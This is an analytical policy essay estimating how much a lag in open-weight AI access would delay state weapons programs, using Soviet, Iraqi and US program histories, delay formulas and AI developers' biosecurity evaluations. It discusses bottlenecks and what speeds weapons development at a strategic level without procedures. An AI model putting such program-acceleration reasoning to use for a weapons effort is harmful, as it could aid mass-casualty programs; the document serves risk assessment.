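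Secrecy kept people from learning things that others in the same government already knew. The Soviet Union guarded its biological program more closely than its nuclear one because the biological program was about to become illegal under international law. Access to the second-generation program required a special clearance, which very few officials had in the early years. Zilinskas concludes that even on the General Staff, only a few people knew about the existing program or the plan to expand it. A private copy of a good model might have helped, since a scientist could consult it without permission to talk to an outside expert, but it would not have contained another laboratory's unpublished results.

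Written instructions do not always convey enough of the skill a process requires. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that developing a militarily useful weapon required skills that staff had built up over time, as well as money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. Better instructions would have helped only to the extent that somebody could put those skills into words. Whether an AI model can put them into words is now disputed.

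Industrial scale-up takes time even when the scientists know what they want. From 1992 to 1994, Iraq enlarged Al Hakam by adding buildings, expanding the electricity and water supply, and installing production equipment that it had to make at home. An engineer with a good AI model might have designed parts of the plant sooner or made fewer mistakes. But builders would still have had to construct it, and sanctions would still have made foreign equipment and spare parts hard to get.

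A program can also make a weapon that its own armed forces don't want. The United States began its biological program in 1943 and developed working weapons, but President Nixon ended the program in November 1969, partly because officials doubted that the weapons were militarily useful. Better analysis might have led officials to doubt the weapons sooner, which would have shortened the program without making it more successful. A government that wants the weapon still has to train troops and decide when to use it. Saddam authorized biological attacks in January 1991 without specifying exactly what would trigger them.

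Outside interruption did the most damage in Iraq. Bombing in 1991 wrecked much of the infrastructure, inspectors then searched for what remained, and sanctions cut off foreign training and technical help. No AI model could have prevented any of this. Advice might have helped Iraq repair or replace some of its equipment, but the regime chose not to restart, mainly because discovery would have ended its chance of getting sanctions lifted. By 2003 it had earned more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels, so a lack of money does not explain the decision either.

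### Were organization and tacit knowledge decisive?

The best-known explanation for slow biological weapons programs is in *Barriers to bioweapons*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She argues that developing these weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a state invests. Her evidence includes extensive interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet programs.

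*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) reviews Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which puts more weight on turning materials, equipment and scientific information into a working weapon than on acquiring them. Many analysts had assumed that acquiring them was the hardest part. Much of what people need to make the weapon work is tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing.

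Organization matters in this argument because tacit knowledge belongs to people and teams. Scientists learn from working beside each other, and one team may need another's help to repeat its results. Managers slow this learning when they split up teams, punish failure or stop laboratories from talking to each other. A secret program has strong reasons to restrict communication between its laboratories. Buying more equipment doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse if the organization grows faster than its experienced staff can train newcomers.

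Living organisms add to the difficulty because they vary and can change during production. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, covers how the challenges of biological programs differ from those of nuclear ones, and the failures of well-funded states.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think that people have made too much of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, argue that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. Their argument has three parts:

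1. A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. Brent and McKelvey treat this as evidence that a motivated person can do difficult technical work without the training that tacit-knowledge arguments seem to require.
2. From that case, and from earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures in virology, they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed. They argue that a language model can describe these elements in words.
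3. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. From this they conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

One of the three models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight. If Brent and McKelvey are right about it, the lag for that level of help ended in 2024, and any state that wanted the model has had time to download it.

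The Norwegian bombing shows that complex chemistry doesn't always require an apprenticeship, but a single success can't show how many people tried something similar and failed. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the cases in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, is a counterexample. The Japanese cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It had more success with a chemical weapon, which it used on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Norwegian bomb was also chemical, so it may be a poor guide to work with living organisms.

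A model must give accurate guidance to be useful, but the dialogues with models cannot show whether a user would carry out the work successfully. A model that answers follow-up questions might supply most of a skill that consists of steps experts never wrote down, but its answers will help less if the skill depends on noticing small differences by sight or touch. A trial in which people attempted comparable, harmless laboratory work with and without a model would be better evidence than an accuracy score of whether users would succeed.

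Iraq's history partly supports both sides. The regime acted as though its weapons experts were its most valuable asset, raising the pay of former nuclear weapons scientists and preventing them from leaving their jobs or the country. The Iraq Survey Group called the biological staff's know-how Iraq's most important remaining asset in that field. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But a small group produced filled biological weapons for Iraq in only about six years, so whatever tacit knowledge Iraq lacked in 1985 did not delay it for decades. The weapons may have been crude, and the Survey Group describes Iraq as still working towards a "mature" program after 1991.

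After 1996 Iraq had experienced biological specialists but no program. The leadership had other priorities, and skilled people were not enough to restart the work without an order. This counts against any theory that treats knowledge as the decisive factor.

The Soviet case fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organization better than the one about tacit knowledge. Soviet bioscience was well behind Western work by 1970, partly because Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years. According to Zilinskas, scientists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering "played the military card" to get support. Much of the basic science was available in foreign journals, but the Soviet Union lacked a research community that could use it, and the state took years to build one.

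Ben Ouagrham-Gormley seems closer to right about how long a state takes to produce a dependable military weapon, because so many of the documented delays had nothing to do with finding information. Brent and McKelvey's argument matters more for the stages in which a small team is learning an unfamiliar technique. A model that conveyed some tacit knowledge could shorten those stages for a state, but delays elsewhere could still hold up the program.

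### Why the historical record may mislead

Historians know most about programs that a government abandoned or an outsider exposed. A program that quickly produced what its leaders wanted and stayed secret would be missing from the table. The known cases therefore probably make weapons development look slower and less successful than it has been. Nobody can say by how much without knowing how many programs are missing.

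The Soviet program shows how little outsiders can know about a state weapons program. Western intelligence agencies knew very little about it between the world wars, and its full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Most of what historians have learned since comes from former Biopreparat employees, who did not have access to the highest-level decisions. According to Zilinskas, a two-volume study of Soviet strategic planning, based on interviews with former senior officials and analysts between 1990 and 1993, never uses the words "biology" or "biological".

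Witnesses can also have reasons to distort their accounts. The Iraq Survey Group warns that detained officials feared prosecution and often shifted blame onto people who were dead or out of reach. Veterans of a weapons program may exaggerate how much depended on their personal skill, though they may also be right. The people who did the work are still the best source on why an experiment kept failing.

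All these programs also began before modern biotechnology and well before useful AI models. Genetic engineering was a new and scarce skill when the Soviet Union reorganized its program around it. Laboratories in many countries now use it routinely, and they can buy services that a program in the 1970s would have had to build itself. A new program might therefore spend much less time on laboratory research. There is less reason to expect faster political decisions, construction or military training, so these could take up a larger share of the total time.

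### What the United States says about current programs

The biological section of the U.S. State Department's 2025 compliance report, which covers events in 2024, includes four countries. They are at very different stages, so a delay would affect each one differently.

**Russia.** The department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and that it now has a "highly capable" program that can produce and deploy biological weapons. Renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, which once worked on weapons for the Soviet program, continued in 2024. In 2016 Zilinskas had considered a third-generation program under Vladimir Putin possible. If the department is right, Russia can already make biological weapons, so late access to a model could delay only improvements.

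**North Korea.** The department says that North Korea can produce biological agents for military purposes and can genetically engineer organisms. The second claim relies partly on reports from North Korea's own State Academy of Sciences, which has an interest in sounding advanced. The country still seeks foreign equipment and scientific cooperation, which suggests that its own industry can't meet all its needs.

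The department is less definite about Iran. It believes that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate research to weapons use if its leaders demanded it. The department does not know whether they have ordered officials to preserve that option. If a program's length is counted from leadership approval, the count for Iran might not have started yet, even though some of the necessary staff and facilities already exist.

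**China.** The department assesses that China had an offensive program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated it. It has concerns about Chinese military research on toxins, but does not say that China has an offensive program today.

The report also judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, but probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If so, restricting laboratory equipment would be more likely to delay China than restricting AI models it can already download.

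## How a lag in AI access translates into program delay

If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, a weapons program that relies on open models should finish at most six months late. At worst, its staff could wait six months and then follow the path they would have followed with closed models, because an open equivalent of each model would be available by the time they needed it. Any useful work in the meantime shortens the delay. The delay D therefore lies between zero and the lag L, unless the late finish has knock-on effects such as missing a budget deadline.

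Where D falls in that range depends on how the program uses AI. A model may speed up work the staff could do anyway, or it may do something they can't do at all, in which case the task has to wait for the model.

In both cases the comparison is with a program that gets a model's full help as soon as the closed version comes out. A real closed model might refuse to help, but the comparison shows what a program would gain if the lag disappeared.

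### When AI speeds up the work

Let s(t) be the pace of work at time t in one stage of a program, such as laboratory research, with the best closed model of that date. The pace on the stage's first day is 1, so if s reaches 2 after a year, staff then do in one month what would have taken two at the start. Assume that s never falls, since staff can go back to an older model if a new one works less well.

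A program using models that are L months old works at the pace s(t − L). It has the same total amount of work to do, which is enough to find D:

1. The lagging program goes through the same sequence of paces as the closed-model program, but it begins L months further back in the sequence.
2. During its first L months it works at an average pace a, which is the mean of s over the L months before the stage began. It gets through a × L of work.
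3. After that it repeats the closed-model program's schedule L months late. Because it has already done a × L of work, it can stop before the end of that schedule.
4. It finishes D months late instead of L, so it skips the last L − D months of the schedule. The closed-model program works through those months at an average pace b, so the skipped work is b × (L − D).
5. The work done early equals the work skipped, so a × L = b × (L − D). Rearranging gives **D = L × (1 − a/b)**.

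The period over which b is averaged depends on D, so finding D for a particular s takes some algebra or trial and error. Since s never falls, b is at least as large as a, and D can't be negative or exceed L.

In the formula, delay depends on how much AI's help improves, not on how large that help is. Suppose AI makes a stage three times faster, but that help stopped improving more than L months before the stage began. Then a equals b and D is zero. The program relies heavily on AI but loses no time to the lag, because the older model is just as useful.

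Suppose s is flat until a new model multiplies the pace by k partway through the stage. If the stage lasts long enough for the lagging program to get that model too, a simple rule of thumb for the delay is D = L × (1 − 1/k). With a six-month lag, a model that makes work 20% faster delays the lagging program by one month. A model that doubles the pace delays it by three months, and even a tenfold improvement delays it by only 5.4 months.

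### A worked example

Suppose a stage would take 24 months at its starting pace, and the pace, s, doubles every year. With closed models, the stage takes 15.1 months. A program with a six-month lag starts at 0.71 times that starting pace and takes 18.8 months, so it finishes 3.7 months late. In the formula, a is 0.85 and b is 2.24.

The yearly doubling is an assumption, and the result is fairly sensitive to it. The table gives the delay to the same stage for different rates of improvement.

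| How fast AI's help improves | Duration with closed models | Delay, 4-month lag | Delay, 6-month lag | Delay, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles every two years | 18.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Doubles every year | 15.1 months | 2.4 months | 3.7 months | 7.9 months |
| Doubles every six months | 11.5 months | 3.1 months | 4.8 months | 10.1 months |

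A program also has work before or after the stage that AI doesn't speed up. If that work takes 96 months, the whole program takes 111 months with closed models, and the six-month lag adds 3.7 months, or about 3%. If it takes only 12 months, the program takes 27 months with closed models, and the same 3.7-month delay adds about 14%.

Other work that runs alongside the research can absorb all or part of the delay. If builders need 24 months to finish a production plant, the research finishes first even with the lag, and the program loses no time. If the plant takes 17 months, the research has about two months of slack. The lag uses up that slack and delays the program by the remaining 1.8 months.

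These calculations use the same L for every kind of work, although open-weight models seem to lag further behind on long research tasks than on short questions.

### When a task has to wait for a capability

Some tasks may be impossible for a program's staff until a model reaches a certain level. Suppose closed models reach that level at date c, so open-weight models reach it at c + L, and the rest of the program is ready for the task at date r. The task begins once both the program and the model are ready. If max means the later of two dates, the delay is

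**D = max(r, c + L) − max(r, c).**

For example, closed models might reach the necessary level in month 10 and open-weight models in month 16.

| Program is ready | Task starts with closed models | Task starts with open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 16 | 6 months |
| Month 13 | Month 13 | Month 16 | 3 months |
| Month 20 | Month 20 | Month 20 | 0 |

Only a program that is already waiting when closed models get there loses the full six months.

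The delay also shrinks if the program has another way to do the task. Suppose the program that is ready in month 8 could recruit a specialist by month 12. With closed models, it would start in month 10. With only open-weight models, it would hire the specialist and start in month 12, so the lag would delay it by two months instead of six. Recruiting for a secret program can be slow, though.

Outsiders will rarely know r. They may not know c precisely either, since it is the date when a model becomes good enough for a particular task, and evaluators disagree about whether current models have reached such levels.

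### How much AI speeds up research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of s for a weapons program, or for a harmless laboratory program of similar length. The closest thing to a measurement for a whole research organization comes from AI development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation that drew on internal performance data, staffing and computing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

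METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the earlier pace to March 2024 through October 2025 and gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 for the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

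If AI really did bring Anthropic close to double its earlier pace within about a year, the yearly doubling in the worked example is not absurd for a research organization. But AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI, because its researchers write software, which AI models are particularly good at, and can often test ideas on a computer. A biological experiment takes as long as the organisms take to grow, so a doubling is probably too optimistic for a program that depends on laboratory work.

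The controlled trials in biology have mostly studied novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of AI help for novices working in a physical laboratory. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, whether or not they had access to the models. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, all done at a computer. Neither trial provides much evidence about a state's trained scientists, who already have many of the skills novices lack.

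The documents that developers publish with new models contain some evidence on how much AI helps trained scientists. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert "meaningful time" and filling gaps in neighboring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

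Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests a model can partly replace specialist knowledge in planning, although five teams are too few to estimate how much.

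A later exercise comes closer to measuring time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. For work done with the older Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. If the teams spent two working days (16 hours) with each model, they worked about 7.5 times faster with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times faster with Opus 5.5.

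Those figures are graders' guesses, and they cover only the writing of a research plan. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a team writes a poor plan in two days and it fails in the laboratory, the team may lose the time it saved.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, experts found that some of the model's figures were guesses and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. According to Anthropic, people who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them into later work. A state with experienced scientists is therefore likely to have a higher s than a small group using the same model.

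### Why test scores can't stand in for program speed

Models now do much better than experts on written biology tests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organization, records a score of about 61% for OpenAI's model on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test measures how many questions a model gets right, not how long work takes, so a score almost three times the expert baseline doesn't mean a virologist would work three times as fast with the model.

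The delay formula also depends on how much AI's help changes over time, but a high score measures only the level of help at one point. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. If the models' usefulness had changed as little as these scores, the lag between the two would delay a program very little. But two successive versions are too close together to show whether progress has leveled off.

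A faster answer may also save only a small part of the time an experiment takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. If a scientist spends half a day writing a protocol and three weeks carrying it out, having a model write it instantly saves about 3% of the total. The institute also thinks AI might shorten one design task, done entirely on a computer, from weeks to days. That would save more time, but only if the program was waiting for the design.

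The same reasoning applies to the 7.5-fold speedup from Anthropic's exercise. If desk work takes up 20% of a research stage without AI, and the model speeds up all of it by that factor, the whole stage goes only 1.21 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the stage would go only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80% would be unchanged.

The lag matters even less because a lagging program still has an older model. If a better model raises the speedup for desk work from 4.2 times to 7.5 times partway through the stage, the pace of the whole stage rises by about 2.5%. A six-month lag in getting that model then delays the stage by less than five days. If desk work makes up half of the stage, the delay is about two weeks.

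AI could save much more time than this arithmetic suggests if it predicted results well enough for scientists to skip experiments that would have failed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of this ability. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI compares its estimates with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A high score on a larger test of this kind would be better evidence about research speed than a high score on exam questions.

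AISI's results on troubleshooting support the same conclusion. It found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix problems with laboratory experiments. Good troubleshooting could save a team several failed attempts, each of which might take weeks. But AISI's figure measures the quality of the help, not how much sooner the experiments succeeded.

Teran (2026) argues in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative paper, that trials with people are much more informative about biosecurity risk than ordinary benchmarks. The most useful trial for estimating D would give experienced scientists a harmless project lasting several months. Some teams would use a current model and others a model about six months older, and the researchers would record when each team finished. A comparison with teams that had no AI would not estimate D, because a state can already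 download good models.

### What developers say about help to state programs

Some developers have tried to define a level at which a model would matter to a well-funded weapons program. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", according to the change log on Anthropic's policy page (2026). Anthropic has since replaced that wording.

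A later version of the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026 and described the change as a clarification. The current threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that could replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. A model meets this test if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

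According to the footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programs, and the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023, and the weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

The threshold no longer mentions states, but a small state program could easily fit the description of a well-resourced team. South Africa's Project Coast had a budget on roughly that scale, around $10 million a year. A larger program might already employ the specialists the model would replace, in which case the threshold would matter less. A state that wanted an older, known type of weapon also wouldn't have to wait for a model to reach the threshold.

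In the waiting formula, the threshold is a possible value of c. A program that lacked only a world-leading specialist would be delayed by the full lag, starting when the first closed model crossed the threshold. Anthropic judges that none of its models has crossed it. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would put a model above it.

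That judgment rests on little evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It also criticizes Anthropic for reporting no independent check of its conclusion. With so few ratings, Anthropic could easily be wrong by several months about when a model crosses the threshold, an error as long as the lag itself.

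OpenAI's tests have a similar problem. Turner quotes its account of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of work on harmless organisms without human guidance. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Teran reports that several experts see this as a general weakness of the field, which has produced many measurements without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

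Anthropic's policy mentions states in a separate threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Weapons development is one of the fields listed, and the policy recommends safeguards strong enough to stop even users backed by top-tier states. This threshold is closer to s than the specialist threshold is, because it concerns the pace of a whole research effort. Anthropic will count it as met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

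In September 2026 Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling due to AI. Two months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research, so even a clear answer would not show how much the same models speed up weapons work.

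### If AI shortened the whole program

The worked example assumes that AI would not shorten the other 96 months of work, but a sufficiently capable AI might do so by designing facilities, planning purchases, running laboratory equipment and training new staff. If a program took three years instead of ten, a six-month lag would be a much larger share of it.

To test this with the same formula, suppose AI speeds up all 120 months of work in the example, instead of only 24, and its help still doubles every year.

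| | AI speeds up 24 of 120 months | AI speeds up all 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| Duration with closed models | 111 months | 36 months |
| Delay from a six-month lag | 3.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Delay as a share of the duration | 3% | 15% |

The objection is right that the share rises, from 3% to 15%. Most of that rise comes from the shorter program, since the delay grows by only 1.6 months and can never exceed six. The lag would still cause a longer delay than it does today, because AI would become much more helpful over the life of the program, so relying on older models would be a greater disadvantage.

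There are early signs that AI could speed up laboratory work directly. Teran describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments and ran them in an automated laboratory. But experts told Teran that such laboratories can automate only particular procedures and can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher can. They think that within two to five years, systems that continuously design molecules, test them and learn from the results may remove the need for much of today's hands-on skill.

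Even then, a state would have to build or gain access to the automated laboratories. If AI made the research very fast, slower tasks such as construction and military training would be more likely to determine when the program finished. A six-month lag in research could then leave the finishing date unchanged, so faster AI doesn't always make the lag more important.

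## Whether states can wait, and when months matter to them

A government with no deadline loses little by finishing a weapon a few months late. It has to pay its scientists and keep its secret for longer, but it ends up with the same weapon. The delay matters more when an event such as a war or a change of government could end the program before the weapon is finished.

### Why waiting is usually cheap

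A state can keep a weapons team together even without a program for it to work on. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from nuclear weapons work. Iraq later said that many of its weapons experts had stayed in their teams, in what one inspector called "unreal career fields", according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* reports that Saddam Hussein told his advisers as early as 1991 that he wanted to keep employing nuclear scientists. In 1993 the CIA believed that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though Albright puts the number of key people at a few hundred.

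A team can also do other work while it waits. According to the Arms Control Association, outside analysts in the 1990s suspected Iraq of making progress on nuclear work that it could do with little risk of detection, such as design. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence of a coordinated effort to restart the program, so the suspicion may have been wrong, but the staff could have done such work if Saddam had ordered it. Similarly, a program waiting for a better AI model can put up buildings, buy equipment, train people, and use an older model for the tasks that model does well.

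The program can then switch to each new model as it appears, and can be fairly confident that another will follow. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, argues that once one company has built a system with a given ability, a handful of others can usually do so within months, because developers have few secret techniques left. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, points out that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. That example concerns general reasoning, and Adler only predicts that biological abilities will spread equally fast.

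If models keep improving, a program can deliberately delay work and lose less time than it spent waiting. In the earlier example of a 24-month research stage, with AI help that doubles the pace every year, a program that starts immediately with closed models finishes in 15.1 months. If it starts six months later, it has better models throughout, so it finishes only 2.8 months later and pays for about three fewer months of research.

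Waiting doesn't help a program that can't use what it already has. Libya tried to get nuclear weapons for three decades and never came close. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who often didn't turn up for work, and equipment that staff left in its packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Libya's program couldn't have used a newer AI model either.

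### Nuclear hedging

Scholars of nuclear weapons use "hedging" to mean keeping the option of a weapon without building one. A hedging state acquires the people and facilities it would need, but postpones the decision to use them. In the 1960s, many people expected dozens of countries to have nuclear weapons before long. Levite argues in *Never Say Never Again* that this didn't happen partly because many states gave up their programs or held back from starting one, while others hedged.

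Hedging can be legal, since a country that enriches uranium for power stations gets closer to a bomb without breaking any treaty. According to Global Security Review, the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2026 that gives the kingdom a path to enriching its own uranium. The agreement doesn't prove that the Saudi government wants a bomb. Levite (2019) warns that researchers need good primary sources and should consider other explanations before inferring a state's intentions from its nuclear activities.

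A hedging state cares less about when it could first have a weapon than about being able to get one when it needs to. A lag of a few months hardly affects that ability. The CIA estimated in the 1990s that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb if sanctions and inspections ended. Iraq already had most of the expertise, so getting good advice slightly later would have changed that estimate little.

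The comparison with biological and chemical weapons fails in several ways, with different implications for how much a delay matters. A nuclear program's main bottleneck is usually nuclear material, which is scarce and which inspectors can count, and a biological program has no close equivalent. Much of the equipment for a biological program is also used in medical research and drug manufacturing, so a country can gain part of the ability to make weapons without anyone having decided to hedge. If biological programs more often lack skill than material, late access to a good model could delay them more than the nuclear cases suggest.

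A biological hedge can also weaken faster than a nuclear one. Enriched uranium keeps for decades, but a biological team gradually loses its tacit knowledge if it stops practicing. A state could keep the team in practice with legitimate research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, or perhaps use a model to help retrain people after a gap. Chemical weapons are somewhere in between, because the skills fade but international inspectors check parts of the chemical industry.

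Governments probably also have less reason to rush a biological weapons program than a nuclear one. A single nuclear bomb might deter an invasion, whereas even American officials doubted that their biological weapons were of much military use. But Iraq expanded its chemical program during a war, which shows that a government may want these weapons quickly if it is already fighting.

### When a deadline makes months count

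A delay of D months prevents a government from getting its weapon if something ends the program during those months. Suppose the risk of the program ending is steady, with probability p over T months. For a program that would otherwise have finished, the probability that the delay prevents the weapon is **1 − (1 − p)^(D/T)**.

| Risk that something ends the program | 1-month delay | 3.7-month delay | 6-month delay |
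|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 7% | 11% |
| 50% within six months | 11% | 35% | 50% |

The 3.7-month delay from the earlier worked example would hardly ever change the outcome in a quiet decade, but it could do so about a third of the time on the eve of a war. Both estimates assume invented, steady risks, and real risks are rarely steady. If a state faces an ultimatum with a deadline, even a short delay is decisive when the weapon would have been ready just before that date, but it makes no difference when the weapon was years away.

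War sets the clearest deadline, since an enemy may bomb the facilities and a weapon finished after defeat is useless. Inspections can also set one, if the program has to finish or hide something before the inspectors come. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections, so a secret biological program seldom faces that deadline and can be more patient.

A government that expects an embargo has a reason to buy equipment quickly, but once the embargo is in force, it may do better to stop and wait. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* treats Iraq after 1991 as a nonproliferation success that the countries pressuring it never recognized. Saddam made large concessions but admitted only to what those countries already knew about, and they kept increasing the pressure until Iraq stopped cooperating.

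A change of leader can end a program whose only supporters are in the old government. South Africa closed Project Coast during its transition to majority rule, and Nixon and Yeltsin ended programs their predecessors had kept going. Staff who see such a change coming might hurry to produce something the next government would want to keep, or they might just as easily start destroying their files.

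### Iraq's crash nuclear program of 1990

Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait is a good test of whether months matter, because the government had a deadline, experienced staff and a great deal to gain.

Iraq had wanted nuclear weapons since the early 1970s. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad that it thought Iraq would use to make them, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Albright estimates that it spent more than $1 billion on at least five methods. Progress was slow. According to Braut-Hegghammer, leading scientists promised Saddam in 1985 that they would achieve a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam put Kamel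 in charge of the weapons program.

In 1988 Iraq formally decided to build a bomb and planned to have the first one by the summer of 1991. By August 1990, its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, concluded in *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) that a bomb made with Iraq's own enriched uranium would not have been available before late 1992.

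Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. In the middle of that month, its leadership ordered scientists to make a weapon within six months from the highly enriched uranium in the country's research reactor fuel. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, and the IAEA checked regularly that it was still there. The IAEA concluded that Iraq devised this plan only in August or September 1990, separately from its long-term program.

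Iraq planned to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine visit in November, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. That account gives April 1991 as the target for the final stage, about two months later than the original order implied. Waiting for the inspectors to leave presumably gave Iraq the most time before anyone noticed the missing fuel. In late November, the UN Security Council gave Iraq until January 15 to withdraw from Kuwait.

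The bombing began in mid-January 1991, five months after the order. The effort was already several months behind, and Albright thinks Iraq probably would not have finished even a basic device before that summer or the end of the year. A missile warhead would have taken much longer. The IAEA estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a single low-yield device by the end of 1991. According to NTI, the coalition hampered the project without knowing about it, by destroying facilities and distracting Iraq's leaders. Major details came out only after Kamel defected in August 1995.

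Better analysis seems unlikely to have saved the project. Albright's dates imply that it needed roughly 10 to 16 months, and it had five. To finish in time, Iraq would have had to cut the schedule by half to about 70%. An AI model that did all the analysis instantly could have saved that much only if analysis took up that share of the schedule. A model might have helped with the design problems that took some of the time, but staff also had to process material, make parts and wait for the November inspection.

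Outside expertise had helped Iraq earlier. In the late 1980s, German specialists supplied the enrichment program with drawings, parts, equipment and advice, and Albright considers this help the key to its steady progress. This is good evidence that knowledge can speed up a weapons program, but the Iraqis wanted more than information, and they especially valued one of the Germans for being "very good with his hands". The help lasted about two years, and Iraq was still a few years from a working plant when the war began.

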